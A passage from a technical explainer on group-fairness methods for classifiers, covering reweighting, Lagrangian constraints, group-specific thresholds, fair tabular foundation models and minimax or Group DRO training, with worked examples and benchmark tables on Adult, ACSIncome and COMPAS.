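and can also weight the groups. The new loss multiplies a record's influence on each training step by (1 + *ℓ*)^*β*. When *β* is 0, training is unchanged. When *β* is 2, a record with a loss of 1.5 has its influence multiplied by 6.25, and one with a loss of 0.1 by only 1.21. Minimax algorithms also change weights during training, but in response to the worst group's error. Here each record's own loss determines its extra influence, so a very large *β* would let a few unusual people dominate.

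Xu and Dolatabadi tested the method on *Adult*, comparing people with and without doctorates. With logistic regression, the gaps were:

| Method | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0 | 17.5 points | 28.5 points | 10.4 points |
| *β* = 1 | 15.9 points | 31.5 points | 13.1 points |
| *β* = 2 | 14.5 points | 34.5 points | 16.0 points |
| Minimax | 8.1 points | 48.3 points | 32.2 points |

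The accuracy gap shrank while the other two grew, probably because most people with doctorates earn over $50,000 and the model became more accurate for them by predicting more high incomes. With *β* = 2, worst-group accuracy was higher than under ordinary training but lower than under minimax training. The evidence is thin because only 181 people in the test data had doctorates, so about five different predictions among them could account for the whole three-point fall in the accuracy gap. Overall accuracy also rose, but the multiplier is never below 1, so the model may just have learned faster in the same number of steps.

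### Signs of trouble

Large weights make a model depend on a few people. A common approximation of the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give similarly stable averages, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 1,000 people in the income example, the effective sample size is about 913 with reweighing and 603 when the weights balance groups and labels, because 60 high-earning women then carry a quarter of the total weight. Weights are also unreliable for small groups. If the overall base rate is 30% and a group has 20 members, a single high earner in the group would get a reweighing weight of 6, but two would get 3 each. Intersectional groups are especially likely to be this small. Weighting by race or sex alone avoids such weights but can harm an intersectional group, although *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic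 Data Is Incomplete?* reports that reweighing did so less often than simply rerunning ordinary training.

Weights that depend on the label also distort the scores. With the reweighing weights, a woman with a 40% chance of a high income gets a score of 62%, and a man with a 55% chance gets 44%. A lender who treats these scores as probabilities will misjudge the risk of both. The developer can check for this distortion by comparing average scores with actual outcomes in each group, using unweighted validation data. The developer can reverse it if the weights are known, but with a threshold of one half this also reverses most of the weights' effect on the predictions.

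Before adopting weights, the developer should apply the equivalent thresholds to the unweighted model. If thresholds of 0.61 for men and 0.29 for women give the same validation results as reweighing, the weights add nothing, and the unweighted scores can still be used as probabilities. One advantage of reweighing over separate thresholds is that it requires the group only during training. On *Adult*, Kamiran and Calders obtained very similar results whether or not the model could use sex for prediction. For weights that balance groups and labels, the developer should also try a single lower threshold for everyone, since that alone may find many of the missed high earners.

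## Constraining the gap between groups, in training or by group thresholds

Reweighing computes its weights once, from the base rates, and the developer has to accept whatever gap the trained model has. A developer who wants to keep the gap below a particular size can impose that limit as a constraint, either during training or afterwards by setting a separate threshold for each group. Because the constraint limits the difference between groups, it helps the worst-off group only under certain conditions.

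### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, developed the reductions method that Ding and colleagues later ran on the income data. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimise *ε*(*h*) subject to |*s*ₖ − *s*| ≤ *r* for every group *k*,

where *ε*(*h*) is the overall error, *s*ₖ the selection rate of group *k*, *s* the selection rate of the whole population and *r* the *slack*, the size of gap that the developer will still accept. For equalised odds, true-positive and false-positive rates replace the selection rates.

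The slack *r* here limits how far each group's selection rate can be from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be larger than *r*. In the earlier example of 600 men and 400 women, the women's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.6 times the gap between the sexes, and the men's by 0.4 times. A slack of 3 points therefore permits a gap of up to 5 points.

To solve the problem, split each constraint into two one-sided ones, *s*ₖ − *s* ≤ *r* and *s* − *s*ₖ ≤ *r*, and give each a multiplier of zero or more, *λ*ₖ⁺ and *λ*ₖ⁻. The Lagrangian adds the multiplied violations to the error:

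*L* = *ε*(*h*) + Σₖ [*λ*ₖ⁺(*s*ₖ − *s* − *r*) + *λ*ₖ⁻(*s* − *s*ₖ − *r*)].

If a model meets every constraint, none of the bracketed terms is positive, so *L* is largest when every multiplier is zero, and it then equals the error. If the model breaks a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier can make *L* arbitrarily large. So the model with the lowest *L*, when the multipliers are chosen to maximise it, is the most accurate model that meets the constraints. Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number *B* to keep the calculation finite.

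For fixed multipliers, minimising *L* is an ordinary weighted training problem. Write *λ*ₖ for *λ*ₖ⁺ − *λ*ₖ⁻. Each positive prediction for a member of group *k* raises both *s*ₖ and *s* slightly. Measured against the cost of one mistake, it adds

*δ*ₖ = *λ*ₖ/*p*ₖ − Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ,

where *p*ₖ is the group's share of the records. Suppose the model selects too many men and the multiplier for men is 0.3, with zero for women. Then *δ* is 0.3/0.6 − 0.3 = 0.2 for men and −0.3 for women:

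| | Cost of predicting low | Cost of predicting high | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning men | 1 | 0.2 | High | 0.8 |
| Low-earning men | 0 | 1.2 | Low | 1.2 |
| High-earning women | 1 | −0.3 | High | 1.3 |
| Low-earning women | 0 | 0.7 | Low | 0.7 |

Each person's training label is the prediction with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. A larger multiplier changes some labels. When the multiplier is 1.2, *δ* for women is −1.2, so predicting high income for a low-earning woman has a cost of −0.2, while predicting low income has a cost of zero. The algorithm therefore relabels her as a high earner, with a weight of 0.2.

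For a flexible model that takes sex as an input, *δ* has the same effect as a threshold of (1 + *δ*)/2, which is 0.60 for men and 0.35 for women in the table. Reweighing had a similar effect on the same people, with thresholds of 0.61 for men and 0.29 for women. But reweighing sets its weights once, whatever the resulting gap, while the reduction keeps adjusting the multipliers.

### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

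The algorithm finds the multipliers by repeated training:

1. Start with equal multipliers. The two for each group cancel, so the first classifier is the unconstrained model.
2. Convert the current multipliers into labels and weights, and train an ordinary classifier on them. This classifier is the *best response*, the one with the lowest *L* for these multipliers.
3. Measure how far the classifier exceeds or stays below the slack on each constraint. Add a multiple of that amount to a running total *θ* for the constraint, and set each multiplier to *B* exp(*θ*) / (1 + Σ exp(*θ*)), where the sum covers all the constraints.
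4. Average the classifiers and the multipliers so far. Stop if no other classifier could lower *L*, and no other multipliers could raise it, by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise return to step 2.

The check in step 4 also requires the multipliers' best response. If the averaged classifier meets every constraint, this response sets every multiplier to zero. Otherwise, it puts all of *B* on the constraint with the largest violation.

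The final classifier is a random mixture of the trained ones, which can meet constraints that no single classifier meets. If one classifier selects men 6 percentage points more often than women and another selects men 2 points less often, using the first for a random quarter of people and the second for the rest gives a gap of zero.

A random mixture of classifiers can give two identical applicants different answers. It also returns only a yes or a no, so nobody can rank applicants or move the threshold later. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a *grid search*, which tries many values of the multipliers and keeps a single classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the search has one dimension, because *δ* for one group determines *δ* for the other. With four groups it has three dimensions, or six for equalised odds, which they consider too computationally demanding.

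They tested the method on *Adult* and three other datasets, using logistic regression and boosted trees. It matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and postprocessing, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing lost little accuracy but often left a substantial gap. Almost every method reduced the gaps with little effect on overall accuracy, except on Dutch census data. But the results include only overall error and gaps, so readers cannot tell whether any group's accuracy rose.

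### What the slack controls

The method searches for exact parity in the training data when the slack is zero, and the constraint has no effect once the slack exceeds the unconstrained model's gap. Agarwal and colleagues traced the trade-off between these extremes by running the algorithm with slacks from 0.1 to 10 points. Because the slack is an absolute amount, the same value can be strict on one task and irrelevant on another. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* also uses an absolute tolerance and contrasts it with an earlier approach that measures improvement relative to the unconstrained model's unfairness.

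The slack applies to the training records, and the gap on new records can be larger. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the excess. For most families of models, the statistical part of the bound shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of records used to estimate each rate, so halving it takes about four times as many records. For equalised odds, the records are counted separately for each combination of group and label. The Californian test set described earlier has about 260 Black high-earning women. A true-positive rate near 50% measured on that many people has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a slack of one point in training gives little assurance about the gap on new records for a group of that size.

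### Why equal error rates can require negative weights

A constraint on the accuracy gap shows most directly how training can turn into levelling down. Suppose group A is 80% of the population and group B, which has the higher error, is 20%. Adding a multiplier *λ* for the difference in error gives

0.8*ε*_A + 0.2*ε*_B + *λ*(*ε*_B − *ε*_A) = (0.8 − *λ*)*ε*_A + (0.2 + *λ*)*ε*_B.

As *λ* rises from zero, weight moves from group A to group B. At 0.8, group A has no weight in training. Above 0.8, its weight is negative, so mistakes on group A improve the training objective. If no model can do any better on group B, the only way left to close the gap is to do worse on group A.

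Negative weights also cause a computational problem. Diana and colleagues point out that squared error is convex, or bowl-shaped, only if the weights are not negative. With negative weights, an algorithm that moves downhill may find no minimum, so the researchers could use the equal-error method for linear regression only where the weights happened to stay positive. For yes-or-no predictions, a negative weight on a record can be replaced by a positive weight on the same record with the opposite label. This has the same effect and avoids the problem, but the model then learns from deliberately wrong labels.

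Their minimax method avoids the problem because it limits each group's error separately, which can only increase that group's weight. On a bicycle dataset grouped by season, replacing the minimax model with the equal-error one raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax level and left the other seasons' errors unchanged.

### Penalties, boosted trees and neural networks

Retraining a classifier many times is slow, so many developers prefer to build the constraint into a single training run. The simplest way is to add a penalty, which makes training minimise the loss plus a fixed weight times the gap. The weight works like a multiplier, but the developer has to guess it. It is also harder to interpret than a slack of 2 points, because a weight of 0.4 may leave a gap of 1 point on one dataset and 8 on another.

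Gradient-based methods also struggle to reduce the gap directly, because a small change in a score usually changes no predictions. The gap therefore stays constant and then jumps, and its gradient gives no direction. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) solves this for boosted trees by replacing the count of false positives with a smooth stand-in. For a low earner whose predicted log-odds are *f*, the stand-in is log(1 + exp(*f*)), which rises steadily with the score. Each round adds a tree that reduces the loss plus the stand-ins weighted by their multipliers, then updates the multipliers using the real error rates. Since a boosted model already contains all its earlier rounds, only one model needs training.

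They compared the methods on ACSIncome, with the aim of missing the same share of high earners among men and women. For each method they chose models by a score that gave accuracy three times the weight of fairness. A fairness of 100% in the table means equal miss rates, and the hours cover all the models of each type:

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained boosted trees | 81.1% | 74.6% | 4.6 hours |
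| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.3% | 9.9 hours |
| Exponentiated gradient | 81.6% | 93.8% | 99.4 hours |
| Grid search | 81.8% | 65.8% | 43.8 hours |

The differences in accuracy among these four are not statistically significant, but FairGBM was clearly fairer and took a tenth as long as exponentiated gradient. A second test used bank account applications, of which 1% were fraudulent, and allowed the model to block at most 5% of honest customers. Cruz and colleagues had to leave out exponentiated gradient because it doesn't produce scores, so they could not set a threshold to meet that limit.

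Neural networks are harder to constrain. They learn from small random batches of records, so each step uses only a noisy estimate of the gap, and their loss is not convex. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for this setting and compared four that come close. Two use an augmented Lagrangian (ALM), which adds a squared penalty to the multipliers, and one (SSL-ALM) also smooths the steps. The third, the switching method, reduces the loss when the constraint holds and the violation when it does not. The fourth, Stochastic Ghost, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to choose a direction.

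They trained a small network on 14,333 ACSIncome records from Oklahoma, limiting the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The last two columns give the average distance of the groups' rates from their midpoint, which is half the gap:

| Method | Test accuracy | Selection rates | True- and false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 9.8 points | 15.5 points |
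| Penalty | 78.9% | 9.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Switching | 78.8% | 10.3 points | 16.8 points |
| SSL-ALM | 77.7% | 8.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Stochastic Ghost | 76.1% | 8.6 points | 12.3 points |
| ALM | 75.6% | 5.8 points | 11.4 points |

The accuracies varied by one or two points between runs, so differences that small mean little. SSL-ALM is perhaps the best compromise, but its gaps are still large. One reason is that the constraint limits average loss, and two groups with the same average loss can have very different selection rates.

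In a second experiment, on data from Virginia, Kliachkin and colleagues grouped people by marital status. A well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, but its results depended heavily on the penalty weight. The penalty method met every limit in training but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data.

### Separate thresholds for equalised odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts only its decisions. For equal opportunity, the developer picks a threshold for each group so that the groups have the same true-positive rate. Equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates, which one threshold per group is usually not enough to achieve.

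A *ROC curve*, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, shows why. Equalised odds needs a point that all groups can reach, but each group has its own curve, and the curves may meet only at the ends, where the model predicts the same answer for everyone. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. A group can therefore reach every point between its curve and the diagonal of random guessing, with straight lines bridging any dips in the curve. According to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), under mild assumptions, a model that is better than guessing always has a point that all groups can reach and that is also better than guessing.

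At any false-positive rate, the group with the lowest ROC curve sets the highest true-positive rate that all groups can share. Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 10%, the model finds 80% of high earners in group A and 60% in group B. Group B cannot reach 80% without more false positives, so equalising the groups at this false-positive rate means reducing group A to 60%. The developer can do this by changing a random 25.7% of group A's high-income predictions to low and 2.9% of its low-income predictions to high. The second change is needed only to keep the false-positive rate at 10%.

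If the base rate in group A is 40%, its accuracy falls from

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 90% = 86% to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%.

The classifier now misses 80 more high earners per 1,000 members of group A. Group B, which has a base rate of 30%, stays at 81% accuracy. Group A is now the worst-off group, and worst-group accuracy has fallen by three points, from 81% to 78%.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this loss of accuracy. A decision-maker who loses accuracy in group A has a reason to collect better features for group B, because only a better ROC curve for B would recover the loss. The incentive is real if the errors harm the decision-maker, as they do when a lender turns away good customers. It is weaker if they mainly harm the people misclassified.

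They also prove that postprocessing the best score gives the best equalised-odds classifier, and that postprocessing a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal one. A developer with a good model therefore doesn't need to retrain it. This fits with *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, in which Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that postprocessing matched the other methods they tested.

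A limitation of postprocessing is that it uses only the score, the group and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which these have the same joint distribution. In one, the score profiles people using a stand-in for their group, and in the other it uses a feature, such as wealth, that directly predicts repayment. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but postprocessing changes both in the same way.

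### Relaxing the thresholds

Exact equality forces all groups to one point. Cruz and Hardt allow each group its own point, as long as the points are within a slack *r* of each other. With *f*ₖ and *t*ₖ for the false-positive and true-positive rates of group *k*, and *b*ₖ for its base rate, the problem is to

minimise Σₖ *p*ₖ[(1 − *b*ₖ)*f*ₖ + *b*ₖ(1 − *t*ₖ)]

subject to |*f*ⱼ − *f*ₖ| ≤ *r* and |*t*ⱼ − *t*ₖ| ≤ *r* for every pair of groups, with each point in the region its group can reach. The objective is the overall error rate. Every part of the problem is linear, since the regions are polygons when the data are finite, so standard software for linear programs solves it quickly.

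In the example, assume the groups are the same size and the model has only the one useful threshold in each:

| Slack | True-positive rate, A | False-positive rate, A | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 10.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| 5 points | 65% | 8.1% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| 10 points | 70% | 8.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| 20 points | 80% | 10.0% | 86.0% | 81.0% | 83.5% |

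The first 5 points of slack recover more than 3 of the 8 points that group A lost, partly because the developer no longer has to add false positives in that group. With a full range of thresholds, the developer could do better still for group A by raising its threshold instead of changing predictions at random. Cruz and Hardt show a case in which a slack of 5 points makes randomisation unnecessary.

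### When a constraint helps the worst-off group

Group B gained nothing in the example because its threshold was already the most accurate available. A constraint can raise a group's accuracy only if another available model is more accurate for that group than the unconstrained one.

One such case is a model that the groups have to share. In the earlier example of a single cut-off for hours, requiring equal accuracy leads to the random choice between two cut-offs, which raises group B's accuracy by ten points and lowers group A's by ten. The multiplier needed is 0.3, which gives each group a weight of 0.5. Because both weights are positive, the result is still on the frontier of group errors, where neither group's accuracy can be raised without lowering the other's.

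The other case is a group whose scores are systematically wrong. If group B's scores are too low, lowering its threshold might raise its true-positive rate from 60% to 75% and its false-positive rate only from 10% to 14%. Its accuracy would then rise from 81% to 82.7%. But the developer could make that correction without a constraint, leaving group A unchanged.

A constraint can also help a group in a way that accuracy does not capture. Suppose equal opportunity lowers the threshold for group B, giving a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 18%. Among 1,000 members, the classifier finds 30 more high earners and wrongly selects 56 more low earners, so accuracy falls by 2.6 points. If a positive prediction brings a job interview, group B may still be better off.

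The developer can find out which case applies by reducing the slack step by step and recording each group's accuracy on validation data. Once the worst-off group stops improving, reducing the slack further only lowers accuracy for the other groups.

### Fair tabular foundation models

All the methods so far need refitting, or at least new thresholds, for each task. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) introduced FairTFM, a network trained in advance on 300,000 synthetic tables. In each table, a randomly chosen column serves as the protected attribute. One part of the network predicts the label and another predicts the attribute, and training changes the part they share to make the attribute harder to predict. A fairness weight controls how strongly training does this. The developer then supplies labelled records from a new task, with the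 groups marked, and gets predictions without further training.

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, which combine five prediction problems, eight states and groupings by sex, age and race. With a fairness weight of 0.7, its average accuracy was 72.9% and its average demographic parity gap was 7.7 points. XGBoost with default settings had an accuracy of 74.4% and a gap of 11.6 points, while the strongest ordinary foundation models had an accuracy of about 77% and a gap of about 12 points. Raising FairTFM's fairness weight to 25 reduced its gap to 5.9 points and its accuracy to 68.8%.

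The comparison with exponentiated gradient covers fewer tasks. On ACSIncome in Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat the constrained models on equalised odds and equal opportunity between men and women. When the groups were people above and below 25, the exponentiated-gradient models had the better trade-off on both measures. The other comparison used 12 tasks from outside the survey, three of them based on *Adult*. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

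| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 78.0% | 0.803 | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Exponentiated gradient, demographic parity | 77.7% | 0.695 | 6.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Exponentiated gradient, equalised odds | 77.8% | 0.702 | 8.4 points | 8.3 points |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 75.2% | 0.803 | 4.9 points | 5.6 points |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 70.8% | 0.737 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |

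Exponentiated gradient was 2.5 points more accurate than the milder FairTFM and about 7 points more accurate than the stricter one, but FairTFM had smaller gaps between groups. Exponentiated gradient has a low AUC because it outputs only yes or no, which matters only to someone who needs scores.

The exponentiated-gradient models may not have been at their best. Kenfack and colleagues varied the setting for the permitted violation from 0.01 to 0.90, but the demographic parity gap stayed between 6.2 and 7.2 points. Permitting a violation of 90 points should have no effect and give a model close to plain XGBoost, which had a gap of 10 points. The setting therefore probably did not control the permitted violation, and a properly constrained model might have had a much smaller gap. The models constrained for equalised odds also had a larger equalised odds gap than those constrained for demographic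 parity. The results do not include worst-group accuracy, so a smaller gap may again come from losses in the better-off group.

### Which methods need to know the group

Exponentiated gradient, grid search, penalties and FairGBM use group membership only in training. FairTFM needs it for the labelled records but not for the people it classifies. Separate thresholds need it for every decision, so they cannot be used if applicants do not state their race or sex, or if the law forbids using that information.

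A constrained model that is not given group membership as a feature has to narrow the gap through features that correlate with it. To select more women, it may give higher scores to people in occupations where most workers are women. This also benefits men in those occupations and does not help women in other occupations. Agarwal and colleagues included the group as a feature in every method to make the comparison with postprocessing fair, so their results do not show how much a constraint lowers accuracy when the model lacks that feature.

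## Minimising the error of the worst-off group

A developer can satisfy a constraint on the gap in error between groups by raising the error of the better-off groups. Minimax training minimises only the highest group error, so raising the other groups' errors does not improve its objective. The usual method is to train repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the groups with the highest errors.

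### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues describe their algorithm, MinimaxFair, as a game between two imaginary players. A learner chooses the model and wants the weighted error to be low. A regulator chooses how much each group counts and wants it to be high. The game runs as follows:

1. Set each group's weight *λ*ₖ to its share of the records, so that the first model is the unconstrained one.
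2. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error, Σₖ *λ*ₖ*ε*ₖ.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(*η* × *ε*ₖ), where *η* is the step size.
4. Return to step 2. After *T* rounds, the final classifier picks one of the *T* models at random for each prediction.

In the earlier example, group A was 80% of the population, and the unconstrained classifier had errors of 12% in group A and 26% in group B. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

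0.8 × exp(0.12) = 0.902 for group A and 0.2 × exp(0.26) = 0.259 for group B.

Dividing both weights by their sum gives about 0.78 and 0.22. This is a small change, but the changes compound over rounds. If the learner returned the same model every round, the two groups would have equal weight after about ten rounds.

The example of a single cut-off for hours shows why the final classifier is a mixture. One cut-off was right for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and the other was right for 60% and 80%. Starting from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with a step size of 1, the learner chooses the first cut-off for seven rounds. Group B then has slightly more weight than group A, so the learner switches to the second cut-off. Group A is now worse off, so its weight rises and the learner switches back, and the two cut-offs alternate from then on. After 100 rounds the learner has chosen the first 53 times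 and the second 47 times, so the mixture is right for 70.6% of group A and 69.4% of group B. The best possible worst-group accuracy is 70%. Each cut-off alone has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, so keeping only the last model would lose the whole gain.

Diana and colleagues prove that with a suitable step size, the largest group error is within *ε* of the lowest possible after

*T* = ln *K* / (2*ε*²)

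rounds, where *K* is the number of groups. With two groups, getting within five percentage points takes 139 rounds and getting within one point takes 3,466. Extra groups cost little, since eight groups need only three times as many rounds as two. Each round trains a complete model, however. At about seven seconds a model, the speed at which Gardner and colleagues tuned XGBoost on ACSIncome, 3,466 rounds would take about seven hours.

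The proof assumes that the learner always finds the best model for the current weights. It also concerns only the training records. For new records, Diana and colleagues bound the difference between a group's training error and its true error by a multiple of

√((log(1/*δ*) + *d* log *n*ₖ) / *n*ₖ),

where *n*ₖ is the number of training records from the group, *d* measures how flexible the family of models is, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. The smallest group has the widest bound. In the Californian ACSIncome data, white people outnumber Black people by about fourteen to one, which makes the bound between three and four times as wide for Black people. Since the regulator sees only training errors, a model that has memorised a small group's records will appear to serve that group well, and the regulator will move weight elsewhere.

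### Capping every group's error

MinimaxFair can also give too little weight to the better-off groups. In the example, no available model is more than 78% accurate on group B, so group B always has the higher error and group A's share of the weight shrinks towards zero. A learner that is only approximately optimal may then return a model that is much less accurate on group A but only slightly more accurate on group B.

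The relaxed version of the algorithm avoids this. It solves the problem described earlier, in which the developer caps every group's error at *γ* and minimises overall error. Each group keeps its population share *p*ₖ as a permanent weight and can receive an extra weight *λ*ₖ, which starts at zero. After each round the regulator sets

new *λ*ₖ = max(*λ*ₖ + *η*(*ε*ₖ − *γ*), 0),

and the learner trains with weights *p*ₖ + *λ*ₖ. Suppose the cap is 22% and the step size is 1. Group B's error of 26% is four points above the cap, so its total weight rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Group A's error is ten points below the cap, so its extra weight stays at zero and its total weight stays at 0.80.

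The guarantee for this version is much weaker. For *K* groups and a tolerance of *ε*, the proof requires (1/*ε*² + 2*K*)² / (4*ε*²) rounds, which is 270,400 for two groups even with a tolerance of ten percentage points. A developer therefore has to watch the group errors and stop when they settle.

To trace the trade-off, Diana and colleagues first run MinimaxFair. Its final classifier gives the lowest cap any model can meet. Its first model is unconstrained and gives the highest cap worth trying, because that model already meets it. They then run the relaxed version with a series of caps in between and plot overall error against the largest group error. In the example, the caps would run from 22% to 26%. Straight lines can join the plotted points, because a random mixture of two classifiers achieves any point between them. An equal mixture of the unconstrained and minimax classifiers would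 correctly classify 86% of group A, 76% of group B, and 84.0% overall.

The same method can cap false-positive rates by giving extra weight only to people whose true label is negative, in groups that exceed the cap. Diana and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data, predicting which of 4,904 people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend within two years. Without a cap, the highest false-positive rate of any group was about 37%. The overall error was 39% with a 5% cap and 44% with a cap of zero. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would presumably also give an error of 44%, so the classifier with the 5% cap was only about five percentage points better than that. A developer who saw the full curve could decide that a cap of 10% or 15% is a better compromise.

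### What happened on real data

Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal-error training on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. Both methods used the same kind of linear classifier, which can handle the negative weights that equal-error training needs. Under minimax training, the worst group's error was about 32.5% and the lowest group error was 29.5%. Under equal-error training, every group had an error between 38% and 39%, so even the worst-off group's error was about six percentage points higher than under minimax training.

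This goes beyond the earlier proof, which shows only that no group does better under equal errors. Diana and colleagues explain that equalising the errors within this family of models required choosing one that was worse for everyone.

They measured these COMPAS errors on the training records. A linear rule with nine features can't memorise much of 4,904 records, so the methods would probably differ in the same way on new records, but the exact errors might change. A similar caution applies to their results on 1,594 US communities, where the models predicted the rate of violent crime. The first model's error was highest for communities where Black people were the largest group. Minimax training brought the errors of three groups to nearly the same level and left the error for mostly white communities slightly lower. Minimax models often equalise the highest errors in this way, because when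 one group alone has the highest error, giving that group slightly more weight can usually reduce it. The exception is a group for which no available model has a lower error, such as group B in the example.

Diana and colleagues tested two models on held-out records. One predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups of about 2,200 records each. Its errors on held-out records were almost identical to its training errors. The other classified network connections as normal or malicious, with groups defined by communication protocol. Its largest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on held-out records. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the regulator had been favouring the group that was worst off in training, and a different group was worst off on the held-out records.

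Martinez and colleagues tested minimax training on *Adult* using APStar, an algorithm that updates the weights differently from MinimaxFair. It records the lowest worst-group risk so far, finds the groups whose current risk is at or above that figure, and moves the weights part of the way towards those groups. Moving halfway from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 towards group B gives 0.4 and 0.6, a far larger change than MinimaxFair made. The moves shrink while they bring no improvement and grow again after one that does. At the end, APStar returns the single best model it has found, so two people with the same features always get the same answer. In simulations, it needed fewer rounds than a multiplicative update like MinimaxFair's.

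They left sex and ethnicity out of the features and averaged the results over five random splits of the data:

| Method | Women | Men | Worst of four ethnicity-and-sex groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 92.3% | 80.5% | 80.6% | 84.7% |
| Logistic regression, groups sampled equally | 92.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| Minimax logistic regression | 91.9% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 84.5% |
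| Minimax neural network | 92.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% | 84.8% |

The last two columns come from the experiment with four groups. Minimax training raised logistic regression's accuracy for men, the worse-off sex, by half a point, but did not raise accuracy for the worst of the four groups. The standard deviations across splits were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, so these differences are too small to mean much. The minimax neural network did slightly better, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary neural network, so the improvement may come from the more flexible model rather than from minimax training. These results agree with Singh and colleagues' later finding that minimax training rarely improves on a good unconstrained model.

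Martinez and colleagues got very different results when they predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, so patients who died and patients who survived were in different groups. The ordinary model was 89.5% accurate overall but only 19.0% accurate on its worst group. Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% and lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%. Sampling all eight groups equally achieved most of that gain without a minimax algorithm, with a worst-group accuracy of 66.8% and an overall accuracy of 79.4%.

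### When the training loss and the error rate disagree

For yes-or-no predictions, no efficient method is known for finding the model with the fewest weighted mistakes. Developers usually minimise log loss instead, which violates the assumption behind MinimaxFair's guarantee. When Diana and colleagues use logistic regression, they also update the group weights from the log loss. The guarantee then covers the worst group's log loss, and they call the method a principled heuristic for minimising the worst group's error rate.

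The worst-off group can differ depending on whether we measure error rate or log loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% for everyone in one group. It makes no mistakes, but its log loss is 0.51 because it is never confident. In a second group, it gives the correct answer a probability of 95% for nine people in ten and 5% for the tenth. Its error rate is 10%, but its log loss is only 0.35. A regulator who uses log loss would add weight to the first group, even though the model makes no mistakes on it.

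On a Portuguese bank's records of marketing calls, with groups defined by occupation, the two measures gave similarly shaped trade-off curves. On *Adult*, minimax logistic regression reduced men's log loss from 0.411 to 0.395 but raised their accuracy by only half a point. Developers who want high worst-group accuracy should therefore choose the cap, the step size and the number of rounds by accuracy on validation data, even if they train with log loss.

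With either measure, the regulator will keep adding weight to a group whose error is high only because its outcomes are hard to predict. Men's log loss on *Adult* was about twice women's, and much of that difference may be unavoidable because men have a higher base rate.

### Group DRO, and why it needs regularisation

Group DRO, like MinimaxFair, minimises the loss of the worst-off group, but it was motivated by the concern that the mix of groups may change after training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. The group sizes depend on which tests doctors ordered, and medical practice may change. Group DRO therefore seeks the model with the lowest loss under the worst possible mix of groups. Since the loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, the worst mix consists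 entirely of the group with the highest loss.

MinimaxFair trains a complete model in every round, which would be very slow for a large neural network. Group DRO multiplies the group weights by a similar exponential factor, but after each small adjustment of a single network, so it produces one network rather than a mixture of hundreds.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective can have no effect on a very flexible network. One of their tasks was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. They combined hair colour with sex to define four groups, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The table gives accuracy on new photographs:

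| Training | Average, ordinary | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both networks classified almost every training photograph correctly, including those of blond men, so Group DRO, like fixed weights, had almost no errors left to reduce. Accuracy on new photographs of blond men was low because the networks had memorised this small group's training photographs instead of learning a rule that worked for the group.

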